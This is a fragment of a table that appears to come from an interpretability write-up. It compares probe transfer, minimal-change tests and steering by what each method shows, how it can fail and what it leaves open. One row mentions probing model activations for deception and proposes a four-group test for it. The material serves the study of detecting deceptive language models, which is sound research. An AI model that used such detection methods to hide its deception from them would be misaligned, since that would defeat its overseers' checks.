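| Probe transfer | Activations contain something that the training texts and new cases share | The probe, the layer or the model's representation doesn't carry over | The shared feature may be vocabulary or compliance, and the model may not use it | Several teams have done this for values, emotions and lies; the full four-group test for deception is a proposal |
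| Minimal changes | The response depends on the detail that changes the case | The detail has no measurable effect at that layer or on that answer | Only differences that someone thought to write | Sofroniew and colleagues did this with a painkiller dose; matched texts in which a larger number is good news are a proposal |
| Steering | Adding the direction can change the output | The layer or strength may be wrong, or the direction may detect without controlling | Whether the model normally uses the direction | Several teams have done this; checking every steered concept against unrelated questions is a proposal |
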